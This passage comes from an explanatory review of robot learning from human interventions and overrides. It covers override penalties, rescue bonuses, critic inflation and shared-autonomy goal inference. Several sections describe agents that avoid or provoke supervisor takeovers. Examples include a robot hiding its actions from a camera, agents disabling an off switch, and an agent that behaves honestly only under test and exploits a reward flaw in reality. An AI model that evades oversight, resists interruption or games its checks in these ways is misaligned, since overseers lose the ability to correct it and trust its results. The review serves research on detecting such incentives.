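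The same group has since trained real mobile robots from takeovers, again without a task reward (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*).

### Minus one for an override

*RLIF* reduces the idea to a single rule. If the supervisor takes over at step $t$, the robot's action at step $t-1$ gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns from all the recorded steps, including the supervisor's, to bring the total as close to 0 as possible.

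The method doesn't need the corrections to be good, but it does need people to take over at the right times. The paper models this with two policies. The supervisor acts according to $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, which may be poor, but judges the robot by the values $Q_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better. The probability of an override is

$$P=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

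with $\beta$ around 0.95. In other words, the supervisor usually steps in when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than $\delta$.

If people behave this way, and would never override their own policy, the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\tilde\pi}\ \ge\ \max\big(V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},V^{\pi_{\text{exp}}}\big)-\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ reflects how often its actions differ from those of the two policies. The robot can therefore outperform its supervisor. But small tolerated losses add up. With a discount of 0.99, a supervisor who lets the robot lose 0.05 at every step could end up with a policy that is worse by as much as 5.

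The simulations used strong, medium and weak supervisors. Averaged over all three, and with 100 as the score of a good reference policy, the results were:

| Task | RLIF, overrides after poor actions | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 44 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 65 |

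RLIF's advantage over copying the supervisor was largest when the supervisor was weak. On a hopping task, RLIF reached a score of 108 with a supervisor that scored about 15, while HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor, reached 25.

Random overrides contain no information about which actions were bad, yet RLIF still scored 91 in hopping with them. Some of its success must therefore come from something else, perhaps the example data it starts with or the supervisor's steps during takeovers.

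On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Its failure under Teegavarapu and colleagues' human supervisors may be due to the timing of their interventions, since the supervisors reacted more to a lack of progress than to single poor actions.

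### Why avoiding overrides doesn't define the task

Even with perfect timing, an agent can learn only what to avoid from a penalty for overrides. If a supervisor objects to only one action in one state, every policy that never takes that action there gets a perfect score of 0 under RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues describe this problem geometrically.

They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

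$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor stops the agent after action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's override rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The possible visit patterns $d$ together form a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The override rate is a weighted sum of the entries of $d$, so it is lowest on one of the solid's faces, which may be a single corner or a whole side. If two patterns avoid every override, so does any mixture of them, which is why the solutions fill the face.

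The overrides are *informative* if every policy on that face does the task about equally well. With $r^*$ for the true reward, which the agent never sees, the measure is the largest difference between any two of them:

$$\max_{d,\,d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the face. A supervisor who stops every departure from the one best policy leaves only that policy, and the difference is 0. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent disasters leaves many policies, from excellent to useless. The number of overrides is a poor guide to this. A hundred stops for the same mistake rule out only that mistake.

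The example of a supervisor stopping a lander that descends too fast near the ground comes from Lunar Lander, a standard simulation. When the researchers trained the lander with RLIF, it learned to stay away from the ground. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as expected if many policies are equally good by RLIF's measure.

RLIF's underlying algorithm breaks ties by favouring variety in the agent's actions. But Pronovost and colleagues show that choosing among the remaining policies this way is equivalent to pursuing variety with a task reward of zero everywhere. They also prove that no fixed tie-breaker works for every task. If at least two visit patterns remain, whichever one a rule picks, another would be better under some reward, so the missing information about the task has to come from another source.

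### Staying close to what the agent already knows

Their remedy is to take that information from the policy the robot had before anyone supervised it, the *prior policy* $\pi_0$. It usually comes from demonstrations and is mediocre, but it contains some idea of the task. The method, residual intervention fine-tuning or RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big].$$

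The first term penalises overrides. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and a small constant $\omega$ sets its weight.

In an invented example, a lander makes a single choice. Its prior policy crashes with probability 0.7, lands with probability 0.2 and hovers with probability 0.1, and the supervisor overrides only crashes. Training with a penalty for overrides alone removes the crashes but scores landing and hovering equally, so a lander that always hovers gets a perfect score. A tie-breaker that favours variety would make it land half the time and hover half the time.

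RIFT's solution to this problem is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}.$$

As $\omega$ approaches 0, the probability of crashing also approaches 0, and the other two options keep their original proportions. Landing then has a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.1)=2/3$ and hovering has 1/3. If $\omega$ is 0.2, the lander still crashes about 1.5% of the time. If $\omega$ is 1, its behavior stays so close to the prior that it crashes 46% of the time.

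How well RIFT works depends on the prior. If the prior had hovered twice as often as it landed, RIFT would hover two thirds of the time. RIFT guarantees that overrides will not become more frequent than under the prior, but not that the agent will do the task well. In one test, the researchers built a prior from the override signal alone, so it contained no other knowledge of the task. That prior landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT hardly improved on it, as the theory predicts.

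The way the software records a stop also mattered. Each stop ended the episode, and a standard learner counts no reward after an episode ends. Suppose the last action earns a reward of −1, the next state has a value of 5, and the discount is 0.99. The target for that action is −1 if the learner treats the stop as final, but $-1+0.99\times5=3.95$ if it includes the reward that could have followed, as RIFT does.

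When the researchers treated stops as final and set the penalty to zero, the lander still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Kendall and colleagues deliberately used the same effect to train their car. The danger is that designers who treat stops as final can create an incentive to avoid them without meaning to.

### Weak, late and mistaken overrides

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on Lunar Lander and two simulated walking and running robots. A well-trained policy acted as the supervisor and stopped the agent when its action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold made the overrides less informative. The supervisor never showed the agent what to do, so RLIF had less to learn from than in its original version.

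RLIF did well with informative overrides and worse as they became weaker. RIFT improved on its prior throughout, and its lead was largest when the overrides were weak and the prior was good. The researchers also made the supervisor on Lunar Lander slow or unreliable, and measured how often the trained policies landed successfully:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 62% | 99% |
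| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps where it should intervene | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the differences between rows in its column mean little. RIFT leads by much more than that in every row except the last.

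Missed overrides do little harm because they only reduce the average penalty. A false alarm also ends the attempt, so the agent never learns what would have happened next. Late overrides put much of the penalty on the wrong steps. Staying close to the prior probably limits the damage, because the agent then changes a behaviour only with good evidence.

Under the rule about fast descents near the ground, RIFT landed while RLIF stayed in the air. The researchers then tightened the rule until it also ruled out the expert's own landings. In response, RIFT approached more slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior had done. But when the rule concerned only horizontal movement, some of RIFT's landers crashed, since nothing in the overrides indicated that crashing was bad.

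These experiments used a simulated supervisor instead of human subjects. Its delays were constant and its misses were random, so over many attempts it caught every type of mistake at least occasionally. A person's misses are more systematic. For example, someone who can't see the far side of a robot arm will miss everything that happens there, no matter how much data is collected.

### A small penalty next to a task reward

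If the agent also has a reward for doing the task, doing nothing is no longer a perfect solution, but it can still be the best one available. Suppose success is worth 10, each failed attempt leads to an override that costs $c$, and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ gains by trying only if

$$10p>c\,(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{10+c}.$$

If $c$ is 10, the agent has to succeed more than half the time for trying to be worthwhile. A beginner would learn to stay still and so get no practice. If $c$ is 0.1, a success rate of 1% is enough.

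*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of about this size on a real robot arm. The arm starts with a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations and learns small corrections to it. Success adds 10 to the reward. Each takeover subtracts 0.05 for the last step before it, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that, about 0.1 in total. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized. The arm also copies the human corrections, and a further penalty on large changes keeps it close to its starting policy, much as in RIFT.

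Res-HIL succeeded 88 to 100% of the time on five tasks, up from 28 to 70% for its starting policies. On the easiest task, inserting a peg, it reached 100% in eight minutes. Without the takeover penalty, it reached 92% after half an hour and still needed frequent help. Without copying the human's corrections, it reached only 20%. So the penalty was useful, but copying the corrections helped more.

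Iavorskaia and colleagues reduce the penalty for earlier steps because those are less likely to have caused the takeover. But the three steps cover less than half a second in total, so if the supervisor reacts slowly, the mistake may come before all of them.

### Three ways to avoid an override

Any of these penalties gives an agent an avoidance incentive, and it can act on that incentive in three ways:

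| Kind of avoidance | What the agent does | Seen in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless avoidance | Does the task well, so nobody needs to step in | Yes, including on real robots |
| Idle avoidance | Does nothing, or leaves out the part that leads to overrides | Yes, in simulation |
| Evasion | Acts where the supervisor can't see or can't intervene | Not in any of these penalty experiments |

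Designers want *harmless avoidance*, and it is common. The car that learned to follow a lane and the arms that learned to insert pegs needed less help because they got better at the task.

*Idle avoidance* has appeared with both human and simulated supervisors. HACO's car never left its starting point under a fixed penalty, and RLIF's lander stayed away from the ground. Idle avoidance can also be partial, as with a car that drives well but never turns across traffic. It is fairly easy to detect because the task isn't done. A reward for progress, a small penalty, or a good prior discourages it.

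*Evasion* is harder to detect because the work may look finished. If a robot arm blocks the camera while it forces a part into place, people would override it less often and the task would appear complete. Someone would have to inspect the part or watch from another angle to notice that it had been forced. The people who run a test fleet can also be tempted to hide problems if others judge them by their override counts.

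The lack of observed evasion is weak evidence that penalties don't encourage it, because most of the experiments gave the agent no opportunity to evade supervision. The simulated supervisors had direct access to the simulation, so the lander could not hide its behavior from them. The real robot arms trained for less than an hour on short tasks, with an operator watching.

The behavior closest to evasion came from the agents that disabled the off switch in the gridworld test. They received no penalty for being interrupted, but the reward they would have lost was enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. An explicit penalty would have increased their incentive to disable it.

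## When being overridden pays: how agents can learn to provoke help

An agent can have a reason to provoke takeovers if it isn't penalized for them. The person who takes over usually finishes the task or brings it closer to success, and most reward functions give the agent the same reward no matter who does the work. In the mug example, the supervisor's rescue raised the value of the careless quick grasp from 5 to 9.05, just above the 9 for lining up first.

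### How HIL-SERL rewards a rescue

Many methods that learn from corrections build on a system called HIL-SERL or compete with it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train robot arms on jobs such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard. The robot acts by itself while an operator watches and can take over at any step with a 3D mouse.

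Apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks, the only reward comes from an image classifier, which gives it when the task looks complete and not before. If the card is in its slot, the classifier gives the reward whether the robot or the operator pushed it in.

The system keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other records steps taken during training. The robot's own steps go only into the second store, while the operator's steps go into both. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so human actions make up a larger share of the batch than of the steps taken in training. If an operator controlled a fifth of those steps, about three fifths of each batch would be human actions.

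The critic learns from all these steps with the target

$$y = r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the robot's policy would take there. Repeated updates carry the reward for success back through the operator's correction, and then to the robot's own steps before the takeover. Those steps include the mistake.

The robots still became independent, and the operator's share of the steps fell to zero by the end of training. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, most of which took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning averaged about 50% success, in most cases with the same number of corrections. When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with ten times as many demonstrations, HIL-SERL's success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the car dashboard task.

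Even so, Luo and colleagues advise operators not to keep giving long, sparse interventions that end in success. They warn that these make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. They offer this as practical advice, without figures. Their own operators gave long, sparse interventions at first, while the policy was immature, and shorter ones as it improved. That practice fits the advice if the harm comes from continuing to carry the robot to the goal, but it is still unclear how long a rescue can safely be.

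### Whose actions the critic is valuing

Rescues can inflate HIL-SERL's values, which may seem odd because its target doesn't assume that the operator will come back. The target values the next state by what the robot's own policy would do there. This makes HIL-SERL similar to Virtual Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt showed disregards overrides in the long run.

The likely reason is a shortage of data. If the operator takes over every time the memory card tilts, all the recorded steps with a tilted card are the operator's, and nearly all lead to success. The critic has to estimate the value of the robot's own clumsier action from these examples. Its estimate will probably be too high, because it in effect treats the operator's steps as actions the robot could take itself.

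If the robot learns to straighten the card, the guess turns out to be right, and the mistake causes only a short delay. If the robot tries and fails, the failures lower the estimate. The estimate stays too high only if the robot can't perform the recovery and the operator never lets it try. This fits the advice from Luo and colleagues to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

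If a learner uses the executed next action in its target, or simply adds up the rewards it received, its value estimates include future rescues. It gives the mistake a high value, which is accurate because the mistake does lead to that much reward while someone is there to help. The incentive to make the mistake lasts as long as the supervision does, and more data won't remove it.

### Inflated values on real robots

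Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They trained a robot arm with HIL-SERL on five tasks and looked at episodes that succeeded after a takeover. A separate model, trained on 20 demonstrations per task, estimated task progress and flagged stretches before a takeover in which progress went backwards. They then compared the critic's value for the flagged steps with the discounted reward that the episode went on to earn.

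HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the value of these mistakes on every task, by between 0.019 and 0.114. The comparison favors the critic, because the reward that the episode earned already includes the benefit of the operator's rescue.

A gap could also appear if the robot would have recovered faster than the operator did, because the critic estimates the value of the robot's policy, while the episode reflects the operator's pace. This explanation is unlikely for the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where the robot succeeded only 10% of the time.

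Their remedy, PACT, lowers the critic's target for the flagged steps. The size of the reduction depends on how the critic ranks two actions at the moment of takeover, the robot's action $a_r$ and the person's action $a_h$:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y-w\,\max\big(Q(s,a_r)-Q(s,a_h),\,0\big).$$

If the critic wrongly prefers the robot's action, the flagged steps lose value. The weight $w$ rises from about 0.05 at the first flagged step to 1 at the last, because the final steps are the most likely to have caused the takeover. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

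Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of human-controlled steps during training fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. When Liu and colleagues removed only the critic's correction on one task, success after 30 minutes dropped from 90% to 60%. So the critic's values for mistakes seem to affect what the robot learns. But the correction also penalizes the steps before a takeover, like the penalty in Res-HIL, and some of the gain may come from that penalty. The estimates from PACT's critic also ended up below the reward earned on all five tasks, by as much as 0.152.

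### A bonus for being helped

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, deliberately makes human control more valuable by adding a bonus $b$ for each step a person controls. The bonus gets the robot to explore where the person led it without requiring it to copy every movement.

With a single critic, the target becomes

$$y = r+b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

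where $\mathbb{1}[\text{human}]$ is 1 if a person is in control and 0 otherwise. As in the mug example, the bonus flows back through the critic's estimates to the mistake that brought the person in.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The *task critic*, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns from the task reward alone. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus for the present step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

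$$y_{\text{opt}} = r+b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big].$$

The policy learns from the optimistic critic, with a small added incentive to copy the corrections. The critic still assigns a high value to each human step, but the bonus for that step can't raise the value of earlier steps.

Suppose that success is worth 1, the discount is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.2. The robot can succeed alone in two steps, which is worth $0.9\times1=0.9$. Or it can make a mistake, after which a person takes three steps to complete the task. If the critic assumes that the robot could repeat the person's steps, the values are:

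| Step | One critic | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Person's first step | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Person's second step | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Person's third step, which succeeds | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With one critic, the value of the mistake is

$$0.9\times0.2+0.9^2\times0.2+0.9^3\times(0.2+1)\approx1.22,$$

so the mistake looks better than succeeding alone. With two critics, only the discounted success remains, $0.9^3\approx0.73$, and succeeding alone looks better.

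With one critic, making the mistake is worth more than succeeding independently once the bonus is above 0.07. Above 0.11, a slow rescue is also worth more than a quick one, because each extra step of human control adds more than the delay takes away. With the bonus of 0.2, a ten-step rescue would be worth 1.52.

Using two critics removes the bonus from the value of the mistake, but that value still includes the reward that follows the human's rescue. The mistake is still worth 0.73, which is correct only if the robot can recover on its own. If the robot's independent attempt works less than 81% of the time, and otherwise earns nothing, the attempt is worth less than 0.73 and the mistake is again the better choice. Q-OIL therefore keeps its own bonus from rewarding mistakes, but the robot can still learn to provoke rescues, as it can in HIL-SERL.

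Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as the robot improves, because people will control a smaller share of the stored steps. But that share falls slowly if the store keeps every step. If a person controls 20% of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, 10% of the stored steps still carry the bonus. They also assume that takeovers will become rare, which an incentive to provoke them would prevent.

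### What happened with one critic and with two

To show the leak, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a fixed start and goal. An agent used Q-learning to look for a route between them, while an unreliable expert sometimes intervened. With one critic, the bonus spread to every visited square, and the agent got stuck before it reached the goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal, and the agent reached it.

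They then varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated robot tasks, with a simulated supervisor that reacted to a lack of progress. Success hardly changed across this range with two critics, but fell as the bonus grew with only one.

With the discount of 0.99 used in simulation, any bonus above about 0.01 makes a slow rescue worth more than a quick one in the worked example, so even small bonuses could cause trouble. But the example is a worst case, because it assumes that the critic gives the robot full credit for the person's steps, including the bonus. In training, the robot earns no bonus when it makes the same movements itself.

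One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort.

Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. The comparison was with the same training without the bonus:

| Task and measure | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
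|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack pocket, success | 0% | 50% |
| The same, human-controlled steps in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans, success | 30% | 70% |
| The same, human-controlled steps in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result is clear and comes from 30 test episodes. The coffee result comes from ten, so the difference there is four episodes. On the backpack task, the number of takeovers fell from 36 to 17. The share of human-controlled steps fell less steeply, so the remaining takeovers were probably longer.

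A bonus for human control therefore doesn't have to make a robot more dependent on people. But the comparison between one critic and two comes from simulation, and it shows inflated values and failed tasks, with agents getting stuck on a grid rather than learning to call for help.

### Cars that drove at the edge of the road

The closest example to an agent provoking help comes from driving simulators. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a car under an automated guardian, a driving policy that took over whenever the car chose an action the guardian would have been very unlikely to choose. The car earned reward for progress along the road, plus 20 points for arriving, even while the guardian was driving.

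Their method, EGPO, limits how often the guardian may step in. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\text{reward}-\lambda\,(\text{takeovers}-C),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers allowed per episode. The price $\lambda$ rises while the car exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. A designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance. Guessing can go badly: in *HAIM-DRL* (2024), as in HACO, a car that paid a fixed price of 1 per takeover never left its starting point.

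With the limit, EGPO's car reached its destination 85% of the time on new roads without the guardian. When the researchers removed the limit, the guardian took over extremely often during training, and the car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. Without the guardian, it left the road every time and never reached its destination. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

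HACO's car did the same under a human supervisor when Li and colleagues, from the same research group, removed the penalty for takeovers. They explain that the critic's values are for the car and the person acting together, not the car alone. Ordinary updates pass the high values of the person's actions back to the steps before the takeover, much as a single critic does with Q-OIL's bonus.

Peng and colleagues write that the car "deceives" its guardian, and Li and colleagues that it learns to "abuse" the human. The behaviour fits those words, but a car that hadn't learned that the edge of the road is dangerous would also drive towards it and trigger takeovers. The supervisor always took over before the car could leave the road, so the car had little experience of what happens when it does. The experiments don't distinguish between learning to seek takeovers and failing to learn about the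 danger, and both would produce the same failure once the supervisor left.

In simulation, agents have learned behaviour that keeps bringing a supervisor in. None of these experiments shows an agent deliberately making a mistake because it predicts the rescue. On real robots, there is so far only evidence of inflated value estimates.

### Testing for both incentives

The simplest test is to remove the supervisor. EGPO's car would have looked competent during training because the guardian was driving. Luo and colleagues similarly note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training was probably too high, because people so often stepped in and finished the task.

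*Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) separates training episodes with an expert's help from those without it. Comparing the two groups works if chance or a fixed schedule decides which episodes get help. But if the expert steps in when the driving goes badly, the episodes without help are the easy ones.

An agent should behave the same way whether or not its supervisor is present. In a grid test that Leike and colleagues designed, an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square, and a supervisor, when present, punishes it for doing so. In the version in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the supervisor is present half the time. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns 47 points and the permitted route earns 41. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent has learned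 to avoid punishment rather than the forbidden square.

*Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in a similar grid with the supervisor present, then removed the supervisor. The agent kept to the best route in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four it ran into a wall, apparently because the grid looked unfamiliar without the supervisor, not because the agent had learned to behave only when watched.

An agent that provokes overrides and one that never learned the task will both fail a test without a supervisor. To distinguish them, a researcher could train copies of the same agent with different probabilities of an override. In the worked example with one critic, suppose the person helps with probability $q$ and the mistake otherwise earns nothing. The mistake is then worth $1.22q$, which exceeds 0.9 once $q$ is above about 0.74. If the agents are drawn to rescues, they should make more mistakes as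 help becomes more reliable. Keeping the number of recoveries in the training data the same would help rule out differences in what the agents had a chance to learn.

The same approach applies when an agent avoids interruptions. In the off-switch grid, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives 42 points for the direct route if nobody interrupts and 38 for the detour that disables the switch. If an interrupted run earns nothing, the detour has the higher expected score whenever the probability of interruption is above about 10%. An agent that responds to interruptions will change its route near that probability. Leike and colleagues want agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", and such an agent would take the direct route at every probability.

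Together, these tests distinguish four kinds of agent:

| Agent | With the supervisor | Without the supervisor | When overrides become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the task | Few overrides, high success | High success | Behaves the same |
| Hasn't learned the task | Many overrides | Low success | Makes as many mistakes as before |
| Provokes overrides | Many overrides, often high success | Low success | Makes more mistakes |
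| Avoids overrides | Few overrides, success varies | May behave differently | Does less, or moves out of reach |

The intervention rate means little without the success rate. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports both, and measures success on separate test roads without the expert. It also counts the steps on which the expert only had to watch. A person who decides when to take over has to watch all of training, which can be a lot of work even when the intervention rate is low.

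An agent that can tell a test from the real task may learn to behave well only in the test. Langlois and Everitt built a small environment where an agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, a supervisor first checked what the policy would do in the simulation, and aborted the task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies learned to be honest in the simulation and to exploit the flaw in reality, so the supervisor had no reason to step in. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both places, and the supervisor kept aborting the task in reality. Each algorithm's learned behaviour was the same across all 100 training runs.

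## Reading an override as evidence of what the person wants

Some methods try to learn why a person stepped in. They treat the person's input as evidence about a goal or preference that the person knows and the robot doesn't. For example, when someone pushes away a robot arm that is carrying coffee over their laptop, the useful lesson is that they don't want coffee carried over the laptop. Copying the correction would teach the robot only what to do in that situation, and treating it as a penalty would teach it only what to avoid.

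Much of this work concerns shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine control a robot together. A joystick usually has fewer directions than a robot arm has joints, so steering the arm by hand is slow and tiring. The robot could help if it could identify what the person was reaching for. Every joystick movement that conflicts with the robot's plan is a small override, so overrides are rarely single events.

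### Guessing the goal from a joystick

Imagine an arm facing a table with a cup on the left and a canteen on the right. The robot gives each object $g$ a probability of being the operator's goal. After each joystick input $u$, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid u,x)=\frac{P(u\mid x,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u\mid x,g')\,P(g')}.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the arm, and $P(u\mid x,g)$ is the probability that someone who wanted $g$ would give that input.

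With invented numbers, the robot starts at 50% for each object, and the operator pushes left. Someone who wants the cup would push left 60% of the time, and someone who wants the canteen only 20% of the time. The probability of the cup becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.6\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.75.$$

A second push to the left raises it to 90%. If the second push went right instead, and the two objects were mirror images, the robot would be back at 50%.

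The 60% and 20% have to come from a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people roughly minimise some cost $C$, such as the sum of squared speeds along the path. For each object, the robot works out how much of a detour the operator has made so far:

$$P(g\mid\text{path})\ \propto\ P(g)\,e^{-[C(\text{start}\to\text{now})+C(\text{now}\to g)-C(\text{start}\to g)]}.$$

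The first two costs add up to the lowest possible cost of a trip to $g$ that includes the path already taken, and the third is the cost of going there directly. If the arm's path so far would be a long detour on the way to the canteen, the canteen probably isn't the goal.

### Blending the robot's help with the person's command

Once the robot has a likely goal, it can mix its own command $P$ for reaching that goal with the operator's command $U$:

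$$\text{action}=(1-\alpha)\,U+\alpha P.$$

The operator has full control when $\alpha=0$, and the robot does when $\alpha=1$. Usually $\alpha$ rises with the robot's confidence. A simple measure of confidence is the gap between the highest and lowest goal probabilities, which is 0.5 after the first push to the left. If $\alpha$ is also 0.5, the arm's velocity is halfway between the operator's command and the robot's. For example, if the operator commands 10 centimetres a second to the left and the robot would move 6 to the left and 8 forward, the arm moves 8 to the left and 4 forward.

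How quickly $\alpha$ should rise depends on the task and on whether the robot has guessed correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, asked eight students to make a robot reach for the farther of two objects by moving their own arms in front of a camera. A *timid* mode added more help as the robot's confidence rose but never took full control. An *aggressive* mode took control as soon as the robot's confidence passed a low threshold. The researchers made the robot guess the right object in half of the tasks and the wrong one in the rest.

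| Task | Robot's guess | Faster mode | Preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About the same | Opinions split |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive, for every user | Aggressive |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30 seconds. The aggressive mode was 19 seconds slower than the timid one on average, but the robot was designed to guess wrong half the time. The aggressive mode would compare much better if the robot usually guessed correctly.

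Faster modes were generally more popular, with a correlation of 0.66 between time and preference, but some users chose the slower timid mode on easy tasks because they felt more in control. After seeing the robot guess wrong, users stopped trusting the aggressive mode because they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the level of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the individual user.

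Blending is still in use, for example in the copilot mode of *Hand-in-the-Loop*, from 2026.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that blends its own commands with the operator's gives little help until it has settled on one goal, which can take a long time on a crowded table. But some movements are useful whatever the operator wants. If the cup and the canteen are both on the far side of the table, the arm can start moving forward immediately.

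Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

$$Q(b,a,u)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,a,u).$$

$b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then heading for $g$ optimally. This cost includes a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

Suppose moving forward has a total cost of 8 whichever object the operator wants. Moving left costs 7 if they want the cup and 12 if they want the canteen. If the robot assigns each object a 50% probability, moving left has an expected cost of 9.5, so the robot moves forward. At 75% for the cup, moving left has an expected cost of 8.25, so the robot still moves forward. At 90%, the expected cost of moving left falls to 7.5, and the robot turns towards the cup.

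*Hindsight optimisation* is a shortcut in this calculation in which the robot plans as if it will know the true goal after the next step. It therefore has no reason to move just to see how the operator reacts. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage because people would probably find such tests frustrating.

A study compared hindsight optimisation with blending in ten people who had experience with robots but had not used either system. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each system. Participants finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation, and both differences were statistically significant.

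Participants noticed that the new method was faster, but they tended to like it less. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to use it averaged 4.1, compared with 4.9 for blending. When asked which system they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), they averaged 2.9. These differences ran against the researchers' prediction, but with only ten participants they weren't statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of it's own".

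In the joystick recordings, some of the people who liked the method let the robot do most of the moving and gave only enough input to point it at the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot even when it was heading for the right object, probably because they wanted to approach the object differently. The system couldn't learn this because its list contained only objects and ways of grasping them, so it treated every push as evidence about which object the person wanted, never about how they wanted to reach it.

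### Assistance without a list of goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) removed the list in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their assistant, the *copilot*, is a Q-learning agent that receives the state of the machine and the pilot's latest command. Its reward depends on whether the pilot reached their intended destination, which the copilot is never shown. By trial and error, it learns which actions succeed after which commands, and so indirectly learns what the commands mean.

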